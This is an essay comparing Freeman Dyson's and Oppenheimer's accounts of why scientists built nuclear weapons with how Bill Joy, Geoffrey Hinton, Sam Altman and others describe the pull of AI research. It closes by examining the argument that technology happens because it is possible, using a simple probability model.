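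Another attraction was the pleasure of working in a group. In *Tim Nunan and Freeman Dyson*, a 2006 interview, Nunan asked Dyson why he thought the Los Alamos scientists had enjoyed themselves. Dyson answered partly from his own experience of working on Orion and designing a small research reactor with Edward Teller. He said both had been exhilarating because a team was making something real and nobody cared who got the credit. He compared it to a camping trip and to team sports. This kind of pleasure doesn't depend on building a bomb, and Dyson admitted that he could easily have been in the Los Alamos physicists' position. He still thought that the enjoyment of building a bomb should have felt different from that of building a reactor, but said it had not.

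### For and against the test ban

In April 1960 Dyson published an article in *Foreign Affairs*, *The Future Development of Nuclear Weapons*, arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. Every hydrogen bomb needed a fission bomb to ignite it, but he thought someone might find a way to do without the fission bomb, which would make hydrogen weapons cheaper and easier to produce. If the Soviet Union found it first, he argued, the United States would be at a serious disadvantage. He therefore wanted American research and testing to continue until the world had a reliable system of international control.

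Dyson also argued that it would be wrong to leave to chance who built a new weapon. He wrote that the designers of 1960 faced essentially the same dilemma as the builders of the fission bomb in 1943 and of the hydrogen bomb in 1951. They had discovered that someone could make a horrible new weapon, and they could either build it themselves or let chance settle who would.

Dyson's article argued against a nuclear test ban on grounds of national security. But a ban would also have ended Orion, which could not fly without nuclear tests of its own. We can't tell how much each reason influenced him, and he may not have known himself. No country has announced a hydrogen bomb of the kind he feared, and he later disowned the argument.

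By 1963 Dyson had changed sides, and he testified to the Senate in favour of the treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. He knew that the treaty was "a death sentence for Orion". He said in *Atomic Dream* that he was persuaded because testing had been doubling about every three years and had contaminated the planet on an enormous scale. Wiesner, a former science adviser to President Kennedy, and York, a former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory, gave the same rate of growth for the total tonnage exploded between 1945 and 1963.

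At first Dyson excused Orion's fallout because the military produced perhaps a hundred times as much. He began to have doubts when the team visited Jackass Flats in Nevada to look for a test site. He found the place beautiful and completely silent, and wondered whether they were really going to turn it into a garbage dump. His testimony is good evidence that someone who has felt the glitter can act against it. It would be better evidence if he had still been working on Orion, but he had been back in Princeton for several years, with a permanent post and other physics to do, so he had much less to lose than the colleagues he had left in California.

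### The bargain at Los Alamos

Dyson went to Cornell University as a student in 1947 and met Hans Bethe, Robert Wilson, Philip Morrison and Richard Feynman, who had all worked at the wartime laboratory. He recalled that they were proud of what they had done but feared that more evil than good would come of it. He was struck by how much they had enjoyed the work: "They did not just build the bomb, they enjoyed building it," he wrote in *Disturbing the Universe*. Bethe similarly said, in a passage quoted in Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019), that he had never seen another group that felt so strongly "that this was really the great time of their lives".

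Dyson connected Oppenheimer's remark that the physicists had "known sin" to their enjoyment of the work. Many Los Alamos veterans had answered that they were no guiltier than anyone else who made weapons to win the war. Dyson thought they had a good point, but he said that soldiers suffered while the scientists at Los Alamos had the best time of their lives, which he called "in some sense sinful". He made an exception for Feynman, whose wife was dying of tuberculosis during those years.

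That is a moral judgment about how the physicists felt at work, and it doesn't explain why they went. People who joined out of fear of Hitler could still enjoy the company and the mountains once they got there.

In the film, Dyson explained Oppenheimer's own case by calling his alliance with General Groves a Faustian bargain, in which a man sells his soul for knowledge and power. Groves supplied undreamed-of money and people, and Oppenheimer got to "do physics on the grand scale". But Oppenheimer said in 1945 that the work had produced little fundamental discovery, so the bargain brought him little knowledge.

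Dyson's 1982 lectures also contain evidence against the bargain. In them he quoted a letter Oppenheimer wrote in February 1943 to Isidor Rabi, who objected to working for the army and did not join the laboratory. Oppenheimer told Rabi that he would take a different stand if he, like Rabi, saw the project as the culmination of three centuries of physics, but that to him it was mainly the development in wartime of "a military weapon of some consequence". Oppenheimer does not sound here like a man who wanted to do physics on the grand scale, though he was also trying to persuade a friend that working for the army was acceptable.

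In the lectures, Dyson put more weight on obedience. He cited a 1932 letter in which Oppenheimer, then 27, told his brother Frank to be grateful for whatever calls for discipline, including war. He also quoted an October 1944 letter in which Oppenheimer assured Groves that the laboratory would rigorously follow its directive to produce weapons. Dyson concluded that Oppenheimer had given up his own judgment, and that of his colleagues, to military authority, and that this was why they did not pause when Germany surrendered. The letters don't fully support this conclusion. Dyson admitted that he had taken the first out of context, and in the second Oppenheimer was reassuring his superior seven months before the surrender.

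Within about a year, Dyson blamed both obedience and arrogance, two very different faults. He combined them most successfully when he discussed what might help. He argued that fear of nuclear war would not be enough, because pride, anger and even curiosity are stronger passions. He recalled that one of his uncles had died in the First World War because he could not resist looking out of the trench. Dyson therefore wanted to persuade soldiers that nuclear weapons were useless and dishonourable. He expanded the lectures into *Weapons and Hope* (1984). *Stepping Back From the Brink*, the Harvard Crimson's review of the book, quotes his proposal to promote disarmament through technology "deliberately aimed toward making nuclear weapons unattractive", such as precise missiles with ordinary warheads.

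### Ted Taylor

Ted Taylor (1925–2004), the American physicist who led Orion, had spent years designing weapons before Dyson met him. He came to Los Alamos in 1949 after failing his doctoral examinations at Berkeley, and turned out to be gifted at designing very large and very small fission bombs. The United States tested one of the large ones in the Pacific in November 1952, and it released about 500 kilotons, more than twenty times the energy of Trinity. His work on small bombs led towards the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon for small army units that Dyson later called the most absurdly dangerous of its kind. At a test in Nevada, Taylor used a curved mirror to light a cigarette from the flash of a nuclear explosion.

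Taylor left weapons design in 1956. In the 1960s he worked for the Pentagon agency that looked after the nuclear stockpile, and came to think that the weapons he had helped design were making the world more dangerous. John McPhee's book about him, *The Curve of Binding Energy* (1974), follows his campaign to warn governments that thieves could make a bomb from stolen material. Taylor later called for the abolition of nuclear weapons and compared his years of designing them to an addiction.

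Two of the usual explanations for working on the bomb don't apply to Taylor. He could not have feared a German bomb in 1949, and everyone knew by then what an atomic bomb did to a city. He did have the Soviet Union to worry about. But when he lit a cigarette with a nuclear explosion, he came about as close as anyone has to personally controlling the bomb's power, and fear of the Soviet Union hardly explains why he did that.

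### Two accounts of the same pull

Dyson called the feeling he described a fault, which implies that people ought to notice it in themselves and resist it. Oppenheimer said that people build first and argue afterwards, but he did not condemn this.

If Oppenheimer was right, you would expect few people to stop while a promising design is unfinished, and more to object before anyone has a good design or after it has worked. If Dyson was right, success should make stopping harder, because people feel the power most strongly when they have seen it, and they should then want a larger bomb, a smaller one, or a spaceship. Those who stop would be people who never felt the pull, or who came to see that the power was an illusion, perhaps after getting some distance from the work.

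The way people at Los Alamos behaved after Germany surrendered fits both accounts. Frank Oppenheimer, who worked there, said in the film that nobody slowed down, although most of their fervour had been against Germany. "The machinery had caught us in its trap," he said, and they were anxious to get the thing to go. The bomb was still unfinished, as Robert Oppenheimer's account requires, and their eagerness could be the feeling Dyson meant. Military discipline and the war with Japan would also have kept people at work.

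The two accounts are easier to tell apart by what scientists did after Hiroshima. Robert Wilson gave up his security clearance at the end of the war and did no more work on nuclear energy. Many others went back to universities and campaigned for international control. Their choices are what we would expect from Oppenheimer's order of events, and they count against taking Dyson's word "irresistible" literally. Teller, who wanted to go on to the hydrogen bomb, fits Dyson's account. So does Taylor, who began working on the bomb after it had been shown to work and stayed for years, although each new design also gave him a new problem of the kind Oppenheimer described.

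Dyson does not fit either account neatly. He turned against testing before Orion had flown, so he did not wait for technical success before arguing about the consequences. He also resisted an attraction he later called irresistible. The most sensible reading is that scientists can decide how to act on the attraction even if they cannot help feeling it.

### Memories as evidence of motive

Dyson is a good witness to his own excitement about Orion, which he had little to gain by confessing. He is less reliable on Los Alamos, where he never worked during the war, and his memory for facts was uneven. In the 1982 lectures he said the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos on 9 May 1945, as the war in Europe ended. Historians usually date the departure to late 1944, and the discrepancy matters because Dyson used the date to show that one man had stopped at exactly the right moment.

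Another difficulty is that Dyson spoke in the film roughly twenty years after Orion, and the filmmakers chose which of his words to keep and where to put them. WIST (2022), an online collection of quotations, credits the script to David Peoples, Janet Peoples and Else. The filmmakers placed the passage near the end, where it sounds like a judgment on the whole story of the bomb, although Dyson introduces it as something he felt himself.

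Documents from the time are not necessarily better evidence of Dyson's motives than his later confession. In 1960 he wrote about Soviet weapons and the duty not to leave things to chance, and those may have been his real reasons. But his strong desire to fly to Saturn in a spacecraft propelled by nuclear bombs could have made those reasons convincing to him, and he could have stated them in good faith. The confession may therefore reveal a motive that the documents omit, or it may make his motives seem clearer than they were at the time.

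Wilson was more cautious about explaining himself. He said in the film that he would like to think he could have walked away when Germany surrendered. He could not understand why he had stayed, given everything he believed before, during and after the war.

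## How AI researchers describe the same attraction

Bill Joy brought Dyson's remark about the glitter of nuclear weapons into the debate about intelligent machines in 2000. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists whose work led to today's AI models, later did the same with Oppenheimer's phrase "technically sweet". More recently, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has often compared his company with the Manhattan Project, though usually not to describe the technology's attraction.

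### Bill Joy's essay

Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, when *Wired* published his "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in April 2000. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines on the scale of molecules) and robotics, in which he included machines more intelligent than people. He argued that these technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, would not need large facilities or rare materials, so a small group could cause a disaster with knowledge alone.

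Joy devoted a good part of the essay to the atomic scientists. He quoted Oppenheimer's November 1945 speech on the value of knowledge and Dyson's passage from *The Day After Trinity*. He thought the engineers of his day were in much the same position, except that great financial rewards and global competition were now driving them. Dyson had mentioned neither in that passage. Joy evidently didn't think the attraction of the work alone explained what computer engineers were doing.

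Joy felt that attraction too. He wrote that in his best moments as a programmer, the software seemed to be in the machine already, and he released it as Michelangelo released statues from marble. Staying up all night seemed well worth it. This sounds more like Oppenheimer's pleasure in a solution than Dyson's feeling of power. Joy was also very uncomfortable with the thought that his tools might help build a technology that replaced the human species. He wanted people to think harder before they built things and to give up the most dangerous research.

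The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, published a rebuttal the same year, *Promise + Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He called the developments inevitable and asked for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

Dyson disagreed with Joy too. They debated at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001, and Dyson wrote about it two years later in The New York Review of Books. The organisers had asked him to take an extreme position against restrictions, to make the debate interesting. His own view was that the dangers were real, but he strongly opposed Joy's remedies, which he regarded as censorship of scientific inquiry.

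Dyson also wrote that well-known physicists had pushed the nuclear bomb programmes "with great enthusiasm", while biologists never pushed hard for biological weapons, and most of the few who worked on such weapons opposed them. When gene splicing became possible, biologists all over the world stopped their experiments for ten months and worked out rules. If Dyson was right, the attraction he described in his remark about glitter is stronger in some fields than in others, and a profession can learn to ask how a technology will be used before pursuing it. His contrast fits the United States and Britain better than the Soviet Union, which, as he noted, kept developing biological weapons on a large scale after signing a treaty against them in 1972.

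AI researchers are in a harder position than those biologists. A biologist can refuse to make weapons and still study microbes, but an AI researcher who worries about very capable models may find that they are also the most interesting to build and the most useful.

### Hinton's two remarks

Hinton spent most of his career on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells that learn from examples instead of following written rules. In 2015 he talked at a meeting in London with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a well-known book on the dangers of superintelligence. Raffi Khatchadourian reported the conversation in his New Yorker profile of Bostrom, *The Doomsday Invention*. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton replied that he could give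 the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Hinton almost certainly intended the echo of Oppenheimer that Khatchadourian heard. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, Cade Metz of The New York Times reported that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line about what is "technically sweet" when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. Metz added that Hinton no longer said this.

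Hinton's reply to Bostrom is a more troubling admission than Oppenheimer's testimony. Oppenheimer described scientists who put off the question of how their work would be used, whereas Hinton had already reached a bleak conclusion about the likely use and was carrying on anyway. But his admission was also easier to make, because in 2015 he was 67 and talking about something he did not expect before 2070.

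By 2023 Hinton thought the danger was much closer, which is probably why he stopped using the line, though Metz did not report a reason. In the same interview he offered a different justification, saying he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't (also quoted in Fortune, 2023). This does not explain why he did the work, and he did not claim that it did. Both times, Hinton treated the standard justification as something people say, which makes him a more believable witness than most.

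### Rhodes's book

AI researchers often take their picture of the Manhattan Project from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). In a May 2023 interview, *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Rhodes that the book had become "a cult classic in AI". Patel said that people working on AI had recommended it to him because its account of the 1930s reminded them of their own field. Physicists then had a few scientific hints, followed by numbers from which they could work out what was coming, and AI researchers now have scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves as its size, training data and computing power increase. Patel imagined that his friends thought they were at about page 400 of Rhodes's book.

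Kevin Roose of The New York Times also found that *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* was popular among employees when he visited Anthropic in 2023, and some of them compared themselves to modern Oppenheimers. In *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, a computer scientist recalls hearing great things about the book, reading it on holiday and finding it as good as people said.

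None of this shows why anyone went into AI, since many of these readers were in the field before they opened the book. But the book may have affected how they describe their work. Someone who has just read 800 pages about Los Alamos will easily see similarities between the physicists in the book and their own colleagues. Patel said he was trying not to connect the dots too much, and then compared Szilard with Ilya Sutskever, at the time OpenAI's chief scientist. The comparison is loose, because Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a material that could sustain one, and tried to keep the idea secret. Sutskever became known in 2012 for helping to build a working neural network, which he and his colleagues published.

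Rhodes had little doubt that AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy", and he thought people had no idea what was coming. He also told Patel that the scientists he had known were interested in "the Now", where the work was, and not very interested in history or the future. Asked how many of the bomb's builders regretted their work, he said they had gone so far down the road that they didn't really think that way any more, though they did regret what governments had done with it.

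### Altman and the Manhattan Project

Metz had dinner with Altman in the summer of 2019, days after Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Altman showed him the contract on his phone. According to Metz's profile, written four years later and reprinted by NZ Herald (2023), Altman called the Manhattan Project a "project on the scale of OpenAI" and "the level of ambition we aspire to". He was talking about size, and the claim was extravagant at the time, because OpenAI had about 100 employees and Los Alamos alone had thousands. At the same dinner, Altman paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying that technology happens because it is possible, and mentioned that he and Oppenheimer shared a birthday. He also wondered aloud whether he was doing something good or something really bad.

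In July 2025, Sam Altman told the comedian Theo Von, on Von's podcast, that there are moments when a group of scientists look at what they have made and ask, "What have we done?" He gave the Trinity test as an example and said people working on AI had that feeling very deeply. This is the closest he has come to Dyson's account, because he was speaking of a power on more than a human scale. But by the Oppenheimer brothers' own accounts, not all the scientists at Trinity reacted this way.

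Oppenheimer came up again in October 2026, when Vanity Fair editor Mark Guiducci mentioned him in an interview with Altman. This time Altman talked about credit. He said he did not want to show "false modesty", but called AI "a collective effort" by a fairly small number of brilliant scientists and engineers. Peggy Noonan quoted this answer in a Mint column attacking the comparison.

Later in the interview, Altman preferred another comparison. According to *Szef OpenAI mówi o sobie jak o zbawcy ludzkości*, a report on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, he said that thinking of himself as the main character would be a toxic way to live. If history books did mention him, he wanted OpenAI to be remembered for giving everyone something like a new fire. Guiducci said "Prometheus", after the Titan who stole fire for mankind, and Altman repeated the name. Biographers have also called Oppenheimer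 an American Prometheus, but he ran a laboratory that kept its work secret, while Altman was arguing for wide access.

Altman keeps a rod of depleted uranium in his collection of historic objects. He told Forbes India, in a profile published in early 2026, that people had discovered a source of almost unlimited energy and made a bomb a couple of decades later, which he called "a crazy, fast thing". The bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission.

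Altman is a poor example of the attraction that Oppenheimer described. NZ Herald notes that he is not a coder, an engineer or an AI researcher. He sets the agenda, brings teams together and makes the deals. General Groves did most of that work in the Manhattan Project, and people don't usually attribute his role to a fascination with physics.

### From a hard problem to a product people depend on

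Together, the remarks of Oppenheimer and Dyson suggest a sequence. Researchers start to make progress on a hard problem, and success brings them status and good colleagues. They put off asking how their work will be used, and when they return to the question, other people already depend on the work. Some parts of this sequence are much easier to find in AI than others.

AI researchers certainly had a breakthrough on a hard problem. The introduction to WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* calls neural networks "an obscure and seemingly fruitless effort for a long while". In 2012 Hinton and two students, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, entered a network they had built in a contest to recognise what was in photographs. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses for about 15 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26 per cent for the nearest competitor. Google bought their company the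 next year for $44 million. By 2018, tickets for the field's leading conference sold out in under 12 minutes.

Hinton had been working on neural networks since the 1970s, when most of his colleagues thought they were a dead end. He wanted to know how the brain works, and he stayed with the problem through decades of poor results, much as Teller stayed with the hydrogen bomb. Success cannot have attracted him to the field, but the results of 2012 explain much better why thousands of other people joined him.

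Success also brought status. Rhodes told Patel that before the war, the physicist Luis Alvarez used to tell people at cocktail parties that his degree was in chemistry, so that he wouldn't have to explain what physics was. AI researchers have gained about as much status. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and a 2024 Nobel Prize. It is harder to show that anyone did the work to win prizes.

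The evidence that colleagues matter is better. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, and the board took him back within days. Dyson would have recognised their loyalty to the team. But the employees were also about to sell some of their shares at a high price, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

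The AI companies differ sharply from Los Alamos on the question of use because they considered the danger early and gave it as a reason to do the work. Oppenheimer could not remember anyone opposing the making of the atomic bomb, but people argued about the danger of AI before the technology existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, influenced the founding of both OpenAI and DeepMind through his writings, according to NZ Herald. Altman told Vanity Fair that preventing human extinction was one of the reasons for starting OpenAI.

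They did put off other questions. In 2023 Altman told Metz that he was not exactly sure which problems the technology would solve. He expected OpenAI to capture much of the world's wealth by creating AGI and then redistribute it, mentioning figures of up to $100 trillion. Metz reported that Altman did not know how the company would redistribute the money. "I feel like the AGI can help with that," Altman had once told him. Altman was proposing, perhaps not quite seriously, to leave part of the question of use to AGI itself, whereas the physicists at Los Alamos had left it to the president and his advisers.

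Many people now depend on the work. Forbes India put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. In 2023 OpenAI's contracts with investors still gave its board the right to shut the technology down at any time, but each new customer makes that right harder to use. The Manhattan Project had only one customer, the United States government, which could have cancelled it without inconveniencing the public.

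Companies can still hold back a particular product. OpenAI decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra as planned in October 2026, and Altman told Vanity Fair that the company considered it too risky. He also said OpenAI was preparing a version it could release widely, so the decision delayed the product but did not stop the work.

### Other motives

Researchers have other reasons to work on AI, most obviously money, though money explains little in Altman's case. He told Metz in 2023 that he had no stake in OpenAI and a salary of about $65,000. Forbes India reported that he still had no direct equity in 2026, though it estimated his other investments at $3 billion. Paul Graham, his mentor, told Metz that lots of people work on things that won't make them richer once they have enough money, and that Altman "likes power". Altman's brother Max explained it more kindly, saying Altman thought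 he was one of the few people who could change the world through AI research.

Many of the people who work for him do hold shares. Yet Sutskever, whom OpenAI paid more than $1.9 million in 2016, told The New York Times that he had turned down offers several times as large, so money was clearly not the only thing he wanted. It is usually hard to separate pay from the attraction of the problem, because anyone who wants to work on the largest models has to join a company that has the computers, and those companies also pay extremely well.

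In the best-known survey of the field, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 what they expected to happen. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. Many people therefore stay in a field they think could end in catastrophe, but Grace and her colleagues did not ask them why.

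In a 2010 paper, Henry Sauermann and Wesley Cohen studied the motives of more than 1,700 scientists and engineers with doctorates who worked in American companies. Those who cared more about intellectual challenge produced more patents, and so did those who cared more about money. This suggests that the two motives can work together, though the study is not about AI and predates the AI boom.

Some researchers say they build AI because somebody worse would otherwise do it. According to NZ Herald, many of those at OpenAI who fear a catastrophe believe they are best placed to build the technology because they understand its dangers most clearly. In *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as 'this weird emergent thing'*, Lichtenberg (2025) reports that Altman similarly told Von that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would, and AI could then slip out of the control of those most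 mindful of its consequences. In 1945, Oppenheimer listed a version of this argument among the physicists' reasons for building the bomb.

A person with only this motive would stop or at least slow down when the rival dropped out. Almost nobody at Los Alamos did either when Germany surrendered, which suggests that the physicists had other motives too. No AI company has yet seen its most feared competitor give up, so AI researchers have not faced the same test.

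Others expect enormous benefits. Altman told Metz that AGI would bring more prosperity than anyone had ever seen. The physicists had similar hopes. Rhodes told Patel that when Oppenheimer recruited young scientists, he could not say what they would be doing, only that it would certainly end the war and might end all war. Such a belief can be convenient for someone who already wants to do the work, even if they hold it sincerely.

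### Whether large models are "sweet"

When Oppenheimer called the hydrogen bomb design of 1951 "sweet", he was praising a clever invention, and today's AI models don't look much like one. Their makers choose a general design and a task, such as predicting the next word in a text, and then adjust billions of numbers automatically until the model does the task well. Nobody designs or fully understands the finished arrangement of numbers. Altman's phrase "this weird emergent thing", which Lichtenberg used as a headline, isn't how an engineer would describe an elegant solution.

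Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that across AI research, general methods that use more computing power keep outperforming clever methods based on human knowledge. He called the lesson bitter because researchers prefer the clever methods.

The objection is right about the finished models but not about the ideas behind them. In the WNYC Studios interview, Hinton explained that a brain cell only has to set how much weight each incoming signal gets, which determines whether it sends a signal itself. "That's all there is," he said, and he thought this was enough to understand how the brain works. Neuroscientists would add a good deal, but Hinton talks about the idea as if he finds it beautiful. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that he looks for beauty and simplicity when choosing what research to pursue.

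Results that work also attract people, even when the method is ugly. Oppenheimer applied his remark to the atomic bomb, which required enormous factories to separate uranium by slow and wasteful methods. The 1951 design impressed him partly because it was "bound to succeed". Dyson was talking about the attraction of power, which doesn't depend on elegance.

If results are the main attraction in AI, that attraction should last longer than it did for the many physicists who went back to their universities once they had a working bomb. When an AI company finishes a model, it starts on a larger one, so its researchers always have an unfinished project.

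## The argument that technology happens because it is possible

In 2019, Sam Altman paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying "Technology happens because it is possible". This is a short form of the inevitability argument, which holds that if people can build a technology, someone will. According to NZ Herald, Oppenheimer believed that scientific progress made the atomic bomb inevitable. But his closest known sentence to Altman's paraphrase is about scientific discovery, and it supports the argument much less.

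### Discovery and building

Oppenheimer is quoted as saying that "the deep things in science are not found because they are useful" but because "it was possible to find them". Today in Science History, an online collection of quotations, traces the sentence only as far as the epigraph of Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Altman may have found it there, since the book is popular among AI researchers. The sentence does not appear in either of the speeches Oppenheimer gave in November 1945, although in the first he called the work on the bomb "an organic necessity".

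Discovering fission was different from building the bomb. Uranium nuclei can split whether or not anyone wants them to, and they split the same way in every country. Hahn and Strassmann were not looking for fission when they found it. The bomb, however, needed a president's approval, enormous factories and about $2 billion. Governments built it because they expected it to be useful, which is the motive that Oppenheimer's sentence excludes.

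Oppenheimer made the same distinction when he told the Los Alamos scientists on 2 November 1945 that the bomb "is not an idea, it is a development and a reality". Two weeks later he said it was "not a new conception, a new discovery of reality", and called it in some ways a very ordinary thing, full of science that laboratories and industry already used.

Oppenheimer was also careful when he predicted how far atomic weapons would spread, and did not say that every nation would want them. He said they would be very cheap "if anyone wants to make them", and universal "if people wish to make them universal". The United States had spent $2 billion and dropped two bombs, which suggests a billion dollars each. Oppenheimer thought that anyone who simply repeated what the Americans had done would spend about a thousandth of that per bomb. He concluded that the cost would not ruin any nation that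 wanted the weapons.

Some physicists did think the bomb itself was inevitable. Reed, a historian of the Manhattan Project, quotes Otto Frisch recalling that in early 1940 he and a colleague realised an atomic bomb "might after all be possible". By spring 1941 James Chadwick, the British physicist who had discovered the neutron, had decided that it was "inevitable", and he began taking sleeping pills, which he was still taking 28 years later. In a 1969 interview he explained that he had thought the bomb inevitable because the British could not expect to keep such ideas to themselves and some country would act on them.

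Rhodes has made both claims. In a passage that a reader copied into Goodreads' *The Making of the Atomic Bomb Quotes*, he calls fission and fusion "levers embedded deeply in the physical world", which people discovered because it was possible to discover them. That is close to Oppenheimer's sentence. Rhodes also thought the principles behind scientific research made the creation of the bomb inevitable, according to the Nuclear Museum's summary of a 2013 interview. Those principles explain why nobody could have kept fission secret for long, but not why a government would pay for a bomb, a step that Chadwick's argument also needs.

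### Von Neumann, Ozbekhan and Bostrom

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the plutonium bomb, gave a more careful argument in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay published in Fortune in June 1955. He thought the world had become too small for its technology, because the effects of new weapons and machines no longer stopped at national borders. He didn't think banning the worst technologies would solve this, because useful and harmful techniques were so close together that nobody could separate "the lions from the lambs". The sciences were also so intertwined that, in the long run, only an end to all technological progress would work. He could not imagine a modern society accepting that unless the disasters it feared had already happened. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote, and he recommended patience, flexibility and intelligence.

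Von Neumann's argument is strongest for technologies that share most of their parts with something useful. A government can't easily stop research on dangerous AI models without also stopping research on useful ones. But he went further with his main example, climate control, and expected people to intervene on a huge scale within a few decades, perhaps by spreading a thin layer of dark material on polar ice to melt it. More than seventy years later, no government has tried to set the temperature of the planet, although many could probably afford to try.

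Hasan Ozbekhan, a planner who later helped to found the Club of Rome, complained that modern societies had a bad habit of doing things because they were feasible. The title of his 1968 essay, *The Triumph of Technology: "Can" Implies "Ought"*, reverses the principle, usually credited to Immanuel Kant, that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. Ozbekhan wanted planners to decide what they were trying to achieve before they asked what their tools could do. If he was right, technology often does happen because it is possible, but only because the people who approve the budgets think this way, and they could learn to think differently.

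The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most precise version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he calls it the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. It concerns capabilities, such as cheap energy or superhuman intelligence, rather than particular machines. Because it gives no dates, nobody can refute it by pointing to a technology that people have declined to build, since a defender can always answer that they will build it later.

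That makes the conjecture a poor guide to what to do in the next ten or twenty years. Bostrom argued that even if the conjecture is true, the order in which technologies arrive can matter enormously. He recommended slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them, an approach he calls differential technological development.

### Altman's email to Musk

Altman used the inevitability argument to propose the organisation that became OpenAI. On 25 May 2015, when he was president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start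 "a Manhattan Project for AI" with many of the top 50 or so researchers, and give the technology to the world through some kind of nonprofit. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the two men's correspondence with their colleagues.

With the missing steps added, the argument runs as follows:

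1. The technology is possible.
2. If it is possible, someone will build it.
3. One person or company that refuses to build it therefore changes little.
4. A careful person should therefore build it before a careless one does.

Altman assumed without argument that AI was possible, and most readers would agree. But "possible" can mean only that the laws of physics allow something, or that somebody has a method that would work at a price someone would pay. The hydrogen bomb was already possible in the first sense when physicists began discussing it in 1942, but it became possible in the second sense only in 1951. Human brains show that physics allows general intelligence, but in 2015 nobody knew how to build a machine that had it. Altman therefore had much less reason to be confident about timing than he would have today.

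Someone will build a possible technology only if they want it enough to pay for it and nobody else is both willing and able to stop them. Altman evidently thought governments could do something, since he had called for regulation of superhuman machine intelligence on his blog that March. In June he wrote to Musk again about a public letter on the subject. He thought it best to wait for the new laboratory to "get going" and then release the letter with a message beginning "now that we are doing this", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. He expected more people to support it once it was out. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

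A person can consistently believe that governments can regulate how companies build AI but cannot stop them from building it. Waiting to ask for limits may also have been good tactics for Altman, because the founder of an AI laboratory gets more attention than an investor who writes a blog. But it meant he would ask for limits only after he had a stake in what they were.

How much one refusal changes depends on what others do and how much a delay is worth. NZ Herald reports that many people in the field have accused OpenAI of setting off a race by releasing ChatGPT while Google, Meta and others were building similar technology. If they are right, OpenAI greatly sped up the spread of AI, and its founders could have slowed it considerably by staying out.

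The argument excuses the builders only if the technology would arrive at about the same time without them, yet it justifies their work only if they are important enough to change how it turns out. Both can be true, but anyone who makes the argument needs evidence that they have more influence over how the technology arrives than over when, and Altman's email contains none.

The argument also assumes that the careful person can be identified in advance. The founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, had worried about the dangers of AI for years and thought of themselves as careful too. Anyone who distrusts the current leader can make the same argument. Former OpenAI employees who wanted to put more emphasis on safety started Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, who had fallen out with Altman, started xAI in 2023. The argument has helped to increase the number of companies building the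 technology, although it was meant to put it with careful people.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar dilemma in 1973. George, a chemist who needs a job, is offered one in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought a utilitarian, who judges actions only by their results, would have to tell George to take the job. He objected that this answer ignores the difference between what George does and what other people do. Even if the utilitarian is right, George's case differs from Altman's because George would take the job to slow the research, while Altman wanted his laboratory to finish first.

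### A simple model

A little probability shows why so many people find the inevitability argument convincing. Suppose that N actors, which could be companies or governments, are each able to build a technology, and that each has the same chance p of building it in any given year. An actor fails to build it in a given year with probability 1 − p. The technology is still missing after T years only if all N actors have failed in all T years, which is NT failures. If these are independent, their probabilities multiply, and the chance that the technology exists after T years is

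1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Actors (N) | Yearly chance for each (p) | Years (T) | Chance that the technology exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 20 | 87% |
| 4 | 2% | 20 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 20 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 200 | 87% |

If five actors each have a one in fifty chance of building the technology in any year, there is an 87 per cent chance that it will exist within 20 years. If one of them drops out, the chance falls only to 80 per cent, which is roughly what Altman's argument requires. But the average wait for the technology rises from about ten and a half years to about thirteen, and that delay would matter to anyone who could use it to make the technology safer.

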